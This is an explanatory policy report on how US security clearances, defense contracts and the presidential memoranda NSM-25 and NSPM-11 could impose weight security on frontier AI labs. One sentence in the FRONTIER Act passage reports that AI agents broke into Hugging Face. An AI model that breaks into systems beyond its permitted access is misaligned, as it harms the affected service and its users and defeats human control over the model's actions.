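# Using security clearances and defense contracts to impose security on frontier AI labs

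## Why government work gives a hold on AI labs' security

The United States government protects its secrets inside private companies mainly through security clearances and contracts. Clearances determine which people and companies may receive classified information, and contracts set security conditions for firms that sell to the Department of Defense (which the administration and some documents call the Department of War). Both now matter to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2025, the Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. This business gives the government a way to ask for better protection of the models themselves, which no federal statute requires.

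### What a lab has that is worth stealing

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, focuses on them because producing them takes expensive computing power, data and technique. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The defender's one advantage is that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice or block.

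Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns the methods can save the same computing power without doing the research. Methods can also leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a glimpse of someone's screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore put most of their trust in compartmentalization, limiting how many people know the whole of a technique.

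Labs also hold source code, training data and unreleased models. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) count a model's inputs and outputs as assets too, because an attacker could poison the inputs or use the outputs to train an imitation (distillation). They expect unreleased models to become more valuable as labs use them to automate their own research. If they are right, a lab's unreleased models may be the ones most worth stealing.

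Possible thieves range from hobbyists to intelligence services. RAND listed 38 methods of attack, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, tampered equipment, bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired at the lab. The experts it consulted disagreed about the more exotic techniques but broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. Federal prosecutors have already charged a Google engineer with stealing the company's AI secrets. The most capable attacker that Thiergart and colleagues plan for is comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

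### The five security levels

RAND turned this range of attackers into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. For each level it also set a benchmark, the minimum measures such a system would need. The measures accumulate, so a lab at SL3 also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added measures | Government standard in the benchmark |
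|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs | Lowest stage of the federal "zero trust" model for network access |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews | Federal framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to weights, an insider-threat program | NIST SP 800-171, and later the top level of CMMC |
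| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors | FedRAMP High, for cloud services that hold sensitive federal data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence |

NIST SP 800-171, in the last column, is a list of controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for companies holding sensitive government information. CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is the Defense Department's program for checking that contractors have such controls in place. A lab that moves up the scale therefore gradually adopts what the government already asks of its contractors and its own agencies.

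The 32 experts RAND interviewed, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a state's best operation. RAND offered the benchmarks as a guide, not a compliance standard. It judged in 2024 that no organization could yet reach SL5, which would probably require help from the national security agencies.

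The scale has nonetheless become the common measure. Most estimates of the labs' current levels come from outside the companies. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said the levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is enough against criminals and insiders but not against states. It also describes a reported lapse in April 2026, when an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Gaining access to a model is less serious than copying its weights. But the group got in through a supplier, and RAND had warned that one less secure copy or entry point can undo an otherwise strong defense.

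METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists model weight security among the commitments that recur in the policies of twelve developers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that such commitments are not legally binding, and that companies differ on when they would need stronger security and which controls they would then add. They also see a commercial reason to doubt the commitments, since a lab that spends time on security while its competitors do not may fall behind.

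The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that drafted the standard by Thiergart and colleagues, brings together about 100 engineers and specialists from labs, data centers and government to prepare for SL5, the top of the scale. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as shielded buildings and new security features in AI chips.

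### The law as of December 2026

No federal statute sets a minimum standard for how a lab protects its model weights. Mitch and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a binding standard for all developers of high-risk models would need new legislation, and Congress has not passed such legislation since.

The measures under discussion mostly concern what models can do, more than who might steal them. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework under which developers can show advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners see them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly rules out using that framework for compulsory licensing. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make reviews by the National Security Agency compulsory, but the agency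 would be looking for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes an October 22 bill that comes closer to addressing theft because it covers distillation by outsiders, but its standards would be voluntary.

The broadest bill is the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the text as of December 1, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats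 won both chambers in November, and any bill still unfinished when the old Congress ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced.

State law works through disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights, and to follow it. Each company still chooses its own level of security. According to Lau and colleagues, the reworked FRONTIER Act would override only state AI laws that are less strict than its own terms.

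Congress has gone furthest in Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, which requires the Department of Defense to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it acquires. Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026) explain that the Department must then build the framework into CMMC and into the DFARS, its supplement to the federal procurement rules. Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Department would have to comply. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Department must also weigh the costs of its security requirements against the benefits. Section 1513 applies to companies only through their contracts, so it doesn't bind a lab that sells nothing to the Department.

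### What the government can offer or withhold

In the absence of a general law, the government's influence depends on what a lab wants from it.

A lab may want access to classified information because much military and intelligence work requires it. The government can refuse access to any person or company that does not meet its conditions. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) clears and inspects most defense contractors and vets their staff.

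Money is the more familiar inducement, and a contract can carry security terms that a regulator would need a statute to impose. The weakness of this approach, according to Mitch and colleagues, is that it covers only developers that choose to do business with the government, and terms that are too strict may drive them away. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the Department's adoption of AI and made the 2025 awards to the four labs. Presidential directives, currently the June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11, shape what the agencies ask for.

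The government can also offer help that a company cannot buy elsewhere. Mitch and colleagues drew up a list of possible assistance, based on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and on further research. The list includes intelligence about threats, tests in which government hackers attack a lab's defenses, and access to the government's vetting of personnel. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and helps to protect the government's most sensitive networks, has much of the relevant expertise.

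Labs might want the government's help with background checks. Thiergart and colleagues designed five tiers of private vetting, rising from basic checks to verified interviews with the candidate and with references. They called the result the closest a private company could feasibly come to a government clearance, but left open whether it would be enough against a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a lab may also need government support to reach the two highest levels of protection for its training methods. An offer of help gives the government less power than a contract clause, since a lab can decline it without breaking any rule, but it can influence a lab that has no interest in defense revenue.

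### Whose information the rules protect

Ownership complicates all of this, because federal security rules were developed to protect government information held by private parties, and a lab's weights ordinarily belong to the lab.

Three kinds of information are involved. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) defines the first two and sets the rules for how cleared companies protect classified material.

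Information, however important, is classified only if the government has formally designated it as needing protection from disclosure in the interest of national security, or if it is derived from a source that is already classified. The NISPOM rule covers classified information whether an agency gives it to a contractor or the contractor develops it.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a step below classified information. The government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses it, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to control its handling. The Code of Federal Regulations explicitly excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems if it neither came from an agency nor was created or held for one.

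The rest is company secrets, including the weights of a commercial model, the methods behind it and its training code. Trade secret law lets the owner sue a thief and prosecutors charge one, but it does not set a standard for how well the owner must guard the secret from a foreign intelligence service.

Suppose that a lab trains a model with its own money on its own servers, then adapts a copy for the Department using classified records. The adapted copy may also be classified because the lab derived it from those records. The lab must keep both the records and the copy on approved systems and give access only to cleared people with a need to know. The original model is still only a company secret. Its weights may contain nearly all of the capability that a foreign service would want, but they can stay on the commercial network, open to employees whom no agency has vetted. The same gap exists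 for controlled unclassified information (CUI). A defense contract can require the lab to apply NIST SP 800-171 to the systems that hold CUI, but the definition of CUI does not extend that requirement to the servers that hold the commercial weights, even though the SL3 benchmark recommends the same controls for weights.

Section 1513 narrows this gap because its framework covers AI systems themselves, not only the data the government supplies. But it applies only to AI that the Department acquires. A model still in training, with no customer yet, would fall outside the framework unless the Department wrote it into a contract and the lab agreed.

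## What the presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026 order

President Biden signed the national security memorandum NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, and President Trump replaced it with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Both memoranda deal mainly with how military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. They also offer frontier labs some help against foreign spies, but neither orders a lab to protect its model weights.

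### What a memorandum can do

A presidential memorandum instructs the executive branch. All fifteen addressees of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) are federal officials. They must carry it out within existing law and with the money Congress has provided. It gives them no new legal powers over companies, and no outsider can sue to enforce it. A later president can cancel a memorandum with a single sentence, as Trump did with NSM-25.

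A memorandum therefore affects a lab only through a contract or by consent. An agency can make a requirement a condition of a contract, or it can offer help that the lab may decline. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects agencies to turn the policies in NSPM-11 into contract requirements. A lab does not have to change anything until it signs a contract containing such a requirement.

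The President can also tell agencies how to use powers they already hold over private companies, such as the power to review foreign investment. The legal force then comes from the statute that grants the power.

### Theft and procurement under NSM-25

NSM-25 grew out of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was unusually explicit about model weights. It defined "critical technical artifacts" as information that would make a model's capabilities substantially cheaper to recreate, obtain or use, including the weights of any trained model and, in some cases, its training data and code.

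Biden made it government policy to protect American AI companies from foreign intelligence services and to assist them where necessary. Intelligence officials and the National Security Council staff had 90 days to recommend intelligence priorities that would help the government identify threats to AI developers and chipmakers. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways for a foreign actor to disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to keep reducing those risks as far as the law allowed.

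None of this required a lab to do anything. The provision closest to a binding rule covered foreign investment. Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for national security risks, to consider whether an investor would gain access to weights, training techniques or other proprietary knowledge. A lab could not opt out if its deal fell under the committee's review, but the provision did not address hackers or disloyal employees.

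Other parts of NSM-25 depended on companies' cooperation. The AI Safety Institute, within the standards agency NIST, had to seek developers' agreement to test at least two frontier models before release. The Department of Energy had to work out how companies could move their models quickly and securely to its test facilities. Security agencies had to publish unclassified advice on known weaknesses in AI systems, which labs were free to ignore. Biden also made attracting highly skilled foreign AI researchers, with appropriate vetting, a national security priority, and NSPM-11 contains no equivalent.

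Biden's 2024 memorandum set up a slow process for changing how the government buys AI. The Department of Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to form a working group. Within 210 days of the memorandum, the group had to send recommendations to the council that writes the federal procurement rules. The recommendations had to cover objective measures of a system's safety and security, faster purchasing with checks for safety risks, and simpler procedures for companies new to government work. The council would then consider proposing amendments to the rules. A new requirement would have applied to a lab only after the council adopted a rule and a contracting officer put it into a contract.

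A quicker way to set security requirements was through the NSA, whose director oversees the security of national security systems, the government systems that handle classified, intelligence or military work. Biden gave the director 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI used in those systems, and agencies had to follow it. The guidance could have reached a lab through its government customer, but only for the copy of the model that ran on the customer's system.

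It is hard to establish how much of this the agencies carried out. Only the 30-day and 45-day deadlines fell before Biden left office on January 20, 2025. The review of intelligence priorities was due on January 22, the cybersecurity guidance on March 23, the supply-chain list on April 22 and the procurement recommendations on May 22. On January 23, Trump ordered officials to end all the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI models, according to Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. NSM-25 stayed in force until June 2026, but agencies had to report their progress to the President, not the public. When Trump rescinded it, he also rescinded its "associated guidance", so any guidance that agencies had completed under it lost its authority too.

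### The main provisions of NSPM-11

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. Much of its replacement therefore deals with the government's position as a customer.

**Vendor control, section 2(c).** Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They may use "contractual clauses or other means". A clause can forbid a lab from switching off a model, but the lab will still be technically able to do so as long as the model runs on the lab's servers. To prevent this, the government would have to run the model on systems it controls. The lab would then have to put a copy of the weights on those systems, and somebody would have to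 guard the copy as closely as the original.

The approval requirement could also delay security fixes. A lab that found a serious flaw in a model already in military use would need the government's consent before making a material change to fix it, unless the contract made an exception for emergencies.

Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The requirement also covers subcontracts, so a lab that supplies its model through another contractor could lose that business. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year when national security requires it, and must personally report it to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

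In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both connect the memorandum's contract terms with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Crowell & Moring also read section 3(b) as aimed at companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products, but its wording is broader. Section 2 calls for rigorous measures to protect the confidentiality and integrity of AI systems, so an agency might invoke section 3(b) against a vendor with repeated security failures. The agency could end the contract for the government's convenience without proving a breach. To terminate for default, it would have to show that the vendor had broken a term of the contract, and section 2 contains no specific security duties for vendors.

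**Help for labs, section 4(c).** The Departments of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA must develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. NSPM-11 lists what the partnerships may include:

- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which specialists attack a lab's systems to find weaknesses
- assistance with vetting personnel
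- security research that companies cannot undertake alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers
- technical support like that given to defense contractors

The list closely resembles the assistance that Mitch and colleagues proposed in 2025. It is also the part of NSPM-11 that most directly concerns a lab's own commercial models, including models that no agency has bought. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memo directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. But section 4(c) gives agencies no power to guard a lab that declines the offer. A lab that accepts does not have to reach any particular security level in return, although an agency could ask for commitments when it negotiates a partnership. The text lists distillation as a threat but does not mention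 model weights, which NSM-25 had singled out.

Labs may be less free to refuse in practice than they are on paper. NSPM-11 also creates a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems. Crowell & Moring ask on what terms the government would gain access to companies' staff and proprietary knowledge, and whether companies that do business with the Pentagon might be informally expected to take part. A lab with large defense contracts might feel similar pressure to accept a security partnership.

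**Onboarding and computing, sections 4(a) and 4(b).** Defense and intelligence agencies must revise their purchasing processes so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. White House officials must also draw up a roadmap for computing resources, which should include high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI. These facilities could protect the government's copies of a model much better than an ordinary commercial data center could, but building them depends on money from Congress. The roadmap is about the government's access to computing power, so a lab would still train its commercial models elsewhere unless the agencies arranged otherwise.

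**Security practices and tests, sections 5(e) and 5(f).** Agencies must write baseline AI security practices and standard test methods, including ways to verify that high-security AI systems meet requirements and keep meeting them. The practices apply to the national security agencies, but contracts could extend them to labs. NSPM-11 defines AI security as protection "from design through deployment" and includes chips, data centers and models. If agencies put a baseline that broad into contracts, a lab might have to secure the systems on which it develops a model as well as the copy it delivers. A baseline written only for government networks would not cover the lab's original weights.

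| Subject | NSM-25 (rescinded) | NSPM-11 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Help against theft and spying | Labs may accept assistance. Intelligence and other agencies provide it. | Willing labs may enter partnerships. Defense, Energy, intelligence officials and the NSA arrange them. |
| Foreign investment | Labs must answer for investors' access to weights when a deal is under review. The foreign investment committee acts. | No provision |
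| Testing before release | Labs may submit models. The AI Safety Institute leads, with classified tests by the NSA and Energy. | No provision; an executive order of June 2, 2026 sets up voluntary testing |
| Security of AI in government systems | Agencies must follow NSA guidance. Labs meet it through contracts. | Agencies must write baseline practices and tests. Labs meet them through contracts. |
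| Power to disable or alter a model | No provision | Labs must give it up if their contracts say so. All national security agencies act. |
| Procurement | Labs face new terms only after rule changes. A working group and the procurement council act. | Labs get faster entry and may lose contracts for a pattern of conduct. Defense and intelligence agencies act. |

### Which deadlines have passed

All the deadlines in NSPM-11 have now passed. Ninety days from its signing was September 3, 2026, and 120 days was October 3.

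| Product | Due | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the directive on autonomous weapons | September 3 | Not specified |
| Policy on governing AI in national security systems | September 3 | Not specified |
| Annex on sensitive national security issues | September 3 | Classified |
| Computing roadmap | September 3 | Not specified |
| Faster purchasing processes | October 3 | Not specified |
| Security partnerships with companies | October 3 | Not specified |
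| Baseline security practices | October 3 | After White House review |
| Standard test methods | October 3 | After White House review, where appropriate |

The weapons directive, 3000.09, is the easiest of these to check, although it has little to do with theft from labs. It has governed autonomy in weapons since 2012, and NSPM-11 puts it on a fixed revision schedule for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Tan (2026) argued for updating its definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No revised version appears to have come out by December 2, three months after the deadline, though the Department could have issued one without publicizing it.

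Outsiders are much less able to tell whether the security products are late. White House officials review the baseline practices and test methods before publication, so agencies could have met the October deadline with documents that the public has not seen. Agencies could also have changed their purchasing processes or formed partnerships without announcing it. Keeping the baseline secret would prevent labs that do not yet work with the government from adopting its practices.

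### Onboarding without delay

Section 2(a) requires agencies to make frontier models available "without delay", while section 2(c) requires rigorous testing and security. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks agencies must meet both requirements and denies that the government is trading one for the other. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

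The timetable partly supports the second reading. Agencies had to finish both the faster purchasing processes and the baseline security practices by October 3, and NSPM-11 does not require them to wait for the baseline before adopting a new model. According to the White House, the Department of Defense had already announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Those agreements may contain strong security terms, but the terms could not have come from the baseline, which Trump had not yet ordered.

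Opinions of the change also depend on which earlier policy is used for comparison. Klare calls the June directives more cautious than Trump's hands-off policy of 2025. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, compares NSPM-11 with NSM-25 and finds more continuity than change. The two memoranda differ slightly on procurement. Biden asked one working group to recommend both faster purchasing and checks for safety risks, so the same people would have had to reconcile the two. Trump assigned these tasks in separate provisions, to overlapping groups of officials.

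NSPM-11 tells agencies to share AI tools across the national security enterprise and to start joint exchanges of data and models that users can reach from several separate networks. Sharing would let one agency benefit from another's work, but every additional copy or connection gives an attacker another possible way in. Agencies would have to manage that risk while also trying to move faster.

A recent audit gives reason to doubt that they have enough people for this. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, surveyed 10 officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would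 monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February.

The survey was small, included some early-stage projects, and did not measure protection against theft. The principles were also weaker than a presidential order because they came in a departmental memo that officials did not treat as binding. Still, understaffing would also hamper mandatory security reviews, and according to the auditors' report, the Department was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

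A Pentagon software instruction that took effect on September 8 pursues both speed and security by encouraging developers to use AI while restricting which services they may use. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an AI service used to write the Department's proprietary software needs formal cybersecurity approval. Its provider must guarantee by contract that it will not share government data or prompts or use them to train outside models, and must let designated officials audit and monitor the service's use. These guarantees protect what the government puts into the model, but a provider could meet all of them and still guard its own model weights poorly.

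## Clearing the company and the limits of a facility clearance

A lab needs a facility clearance (FCL) before it can handle classified material. An FCL is the government's decision that a company, or a named part of it, may receive classified information up to a stated level. The NISPOM rule in the Code of Federal Regulations sets nine conditions for an FCL, none of which explicitly covers how well a company protects its own secrets. The closest requires that the company not pose an unacceptable risk to national security interests, and DCSA could in principle decide that a lab that guards its model weights badly fails this condition.

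### From sponsor to secure room

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, on the ground that the company needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose. A lab's own secrets cannot justify a clearance, however valuable they are. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage. The need may also arise from a license, a grant or a research agreement, so the lab need not be selling anything. A security partnership that NSPM-11 offers to willing companies could therefore justify a clearance if the work involved classified material.

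The customer then sets the security terms of the contract on a form called the DD 254. It specifies the classification level, the kinds of information involved, and whether the contractor will keep any of it on its own premises. Employees also rely on the form to decide how to mark new material, such as a model fine-tuned on classified records. The form largely determines how much of a lab the contract affects. If it allows access only at government sites, the lab may never need a secure room of its own.

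Next come the people in charge. The company must have three security officials:

- a senior management official, who has ultimate authority over the facility and cannot delegate accountability for it
- a facility security officer, who supervises the daily protection of classified material
- an official who runs the required insider-threat program

One employee may hold more than one of these posts. All three officials must ordinarily be US citizens, and each needs a personnel clearance at the same level as the company's. DCSA also reviews anyone else with power over the company's management, including directors and majority shareholders. It can either require them to obtain clearances or let the board formally exclude them from classified information.

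The company must also complete Standard Form 328, a questionnaire about its foreign ties. The February 2026 version has nine questions, according to Jones's *FOCI and the SF-328*, and a "Yes" to any of them opens a DCSA review. Until the review ends favorably, nobody at the company may handle classified material.

A cleared company must get DCSA's separate approval of its safeguards before it can store classified material. These safeguards can include approved safes, alarms, guards and closed areas for material too large to lock away. A government official must also authorize the company to process classified information on its computers, and the company must appoint a cleared manager to look after those systems. The Director of National Intelligence sets further requirements for the most sensitive intelligence material.

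A frontier lab that wants to run a classified copy of its model itself must put the computers in approved space, which is hard because a large model needs a lot of specialized hardware. The lab can avoid this by delivering the weights to a data center run by the government or by a cleared cloud company. It may then hold a facility clearance without having any approved space of its own.

### Foreign investors and the remedies

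DCSA considers a company to be under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The foreign interest does not need to have used this power. A foreign interest can be a foreign government, a foreign company or any individual who is not a US citizen or national, so a founder with permanent residence counts. An applicant under FOCI cannot receive classified information until it has dealt with the problem to DCSA's satisfaction.

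The Code of Federal Regulations describes four main remedies for foreign ownership. They become more severe as the foreign owner's power increases.

| Remedy | When it may be enough | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign shareholder has no right to a board seat and too few votes to win one | The board identifies the shareholder, certifies that it can be kept from classified information, and renews the certification every year |
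| Security control agreement | Americans control the company, but the foreign shareholder is entitled to a board seat | The board adds at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director and sets up a security committee |
| Special security agreement | The foreign shareholder effectively owns or controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board but not a majority, and access to the most sensitive information may need a special finding |
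| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The foreign shareholder effectively owns or controls the company, and must give up its vote | Cleared US citizens approved by the government vote the foreign-owned shares and run the company independently |

The government may have to make the special finding, called a "national interest determination", before a company under a special security agreement can receive Top Secret information, intelligence from protected sources, nuclear weapons data or certain other categories. A proxy agreement has no such limit because the foreign owner no longer controls the votes. The owner keeps the financial benefit and may have a say in a few major decisions, such as a merger or bankruptcy.

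Several labs have raised money abroad. The Japanese company SoftBank led the funding round that OpenAI announced in March 2025. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, among the investors when it announced its September 2025 round. The remedy depends on the investor's power over the lab, not just the size of its investment. If a foreign minority investor had no right to a board seat, the lab would probably need only a board resolution. If the same investor had a seat, a security control agreement would be the likelier remedy. The two heavier remedies would become relevant only if a foreign investor effectively controlled the lab, and neither announcement suggested that.

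Sovereign funds complicate the assessment because DCSA considers whether a foreign government owns part of the company, whether that government has a record of spying on the United States, and how sensitive the classified work is. DCSA could therefore treat two investors differently even if they have identical shares and voting rights.

A foreign party can also have influence without owning shares. DCSA may require a company to change or end a foreign loan or contract, to rely less on foreign income, or to separate its classified work from the rest of the business. These powers matter for labs that borrow heavily to build data centers or sell widely overseas. A lab that keeps raising money must also update its questionnaire whenever its answers change significantly, so a favorable review is not final.

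All these remedies are meant to keep the foreign owner from gaining access to classified information or interfering with classified contracts. They do not in themselves stop a lab that has fully satisfied DCSA from sharing valuable unclassified technology, such as by showing its training methods to the investor whose influence DCSA reviewed or giving a foreign partner a copy of a commercial model. The Committee on Foreign Investment can examine such sharing when it has jurisdiction over a deal, but its review is separate from DCSA's. Export controls may also apply.

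### Companies without a clearance

Congress tried to extend these ownership checks to companies that do only unclassified work. Section 847 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020 requires these companies to disclose their foreign ties, but the Department of Defense did not propose the necessary contract clause until May 7, 2026. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) anticipated a final rule later that year. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Unclassified Defense Contractors*, written after the comment period closed on July 6, described the proposal as not yet final. Until a final rule takes effect, the section 847 clause does not bind an uncleared lab.

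The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would apply to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million. Before winning one, a company would have to submit Standard Form 328 and identify its beneficial owners, the people or entities that ultimately own it. If the Department found a risk that could be reduced, the company would have to agree to countermeasures and put them in place within 90 days of the award. It would also have to notify DCSA within three business days of any later change that might bring it under foreign influence.

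For uncleared companies, the test would be whether a foreign interest could endanger national security or compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes". That is broader than the test for cleared companies, which concerns classified information and classified contracts. An official might reasonably decide that a model the military relies on is a sensitive system, even if nothing about it is classified.

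The proposal would exempt commercial products and services, which could be most of what a lab sells, unless a designated senior official found that a particular contract posed a national security risk. The Department had not chosen the official when it published the proposal. Its estimate that the rule could affect 37,740 companies assumes that no purely commercial award would be covered. According to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*, government contract lawyers and procurement groups complained that the commercial exception was unclear and that the proposal could delay purchases. A lab selling the Department an ordinary subscription to its commercial model might not have to disclose its owners under this rule.

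The clause, if the Department finalizes it, would govern only who can influence a contractor. It would not set a standard for the servers that hold the contractor's weights, and a lab with entirely American owners could satisfy it without changing its security.

### Clearing a subsidiary and excluding its parent

A lab can limit the reach of a clearance through its corporate structure. If it clears a branch office, its headquarters must hold a clearance at least as high, because both belong to the same legal entity. A subsidiary is a separate company, and DCSA assesses it separately from its parent. If DCSA decides that the parent needs a clearance too, the parent's must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. Otherwise the parent can remain uncleared, and the governing board formally excludes it.

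To exclude the parent, the board adopts a resolution with prescribed wording. The board affirms that the parent will not need or have access to classified information, can be effectively kept from it, and is not in a position to harm the subsidiary's performance of classified contracts. The subsidiary appoints its own security officials, so the chief executive of the whole lab may not need a clearance.

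Clearing only a subsidiary makes sense because it keeps the government's secrets among a small number of people and lets the rest of the company employ foreign researchers, publish papers and deal with overseas customers. But it also places most of the NISPOM rule's duties on the subsidiary. For instance, a cleared contractor must tell the FBI about possible espionage at any of its locations. That duty covers the lab's research offices and training sites if the lab itself holds the clearance, but if only the subsidiary does, suspected spying at the parent's offices may fall outside the duty because they are not the contractor's locations.

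The second half of the resolution is hard to reconcile with how AI labs work. A parent that trains the model determines what it can do, what it refuses to do and what flaws it has. The subsidiary may depend completely on that work even if nobody at the parent ever sees a classified document. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in September 2026. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court found Anthropic's training methods could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model after delivery. The case concerned supply-chain law, not facility clearances, but an official could use similar reasoning to question whether a lab's parent is really unable to affect its subsidiary's classified work.

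If DCSA refused an exclusion on those grounds, the parent would need a clearance, and its senior managers would have to be vetted or excluded individually. More managers and offices would then have security duties, but the commercial weights would still be company secrets that the rule doesn't cover.

A claim that "the lab" has a clearance is incomplete without the name of the legal entity that holds it. The clearance shows only that this entity may receive classified information. It does not show that the entity has approved storage, or that the company's most valuable models are kept there.

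### An invented example

Suppose a lab employs 5,000 people, 300 of whom can access the weights of its best model. It sets up a cleared subsidiary to adapt the model for the Department of Defense, and 40 of the 300 work there. The lab's training cluster stays with the uncleared parent company.

The clearance regime covers 40 of the 300 people with access to the weights, or about 13%, and 0.8% of the whole workforce. The contract has not led the government to vet the other 260 people with access. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to focus its recruiting on them, since any one of them might be enough.

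Even 13% somewhat overstates the protection. The government has vetted the 40 employees, but the rooms and computers it has approved protect only the classified copy of the model. When one of the 40 logs in to the parent's training cluster, he is using an ordinary commercial system.

The lab cannot close the gap by asking the government to clear the other 260. The Code of Federal Regulations requires contractors to keep clearance requests to the minimum needed for their contracts and forbids them to build up a reserve of cleared employees. A person who works only on the commercial model has no classified task to justify a request.

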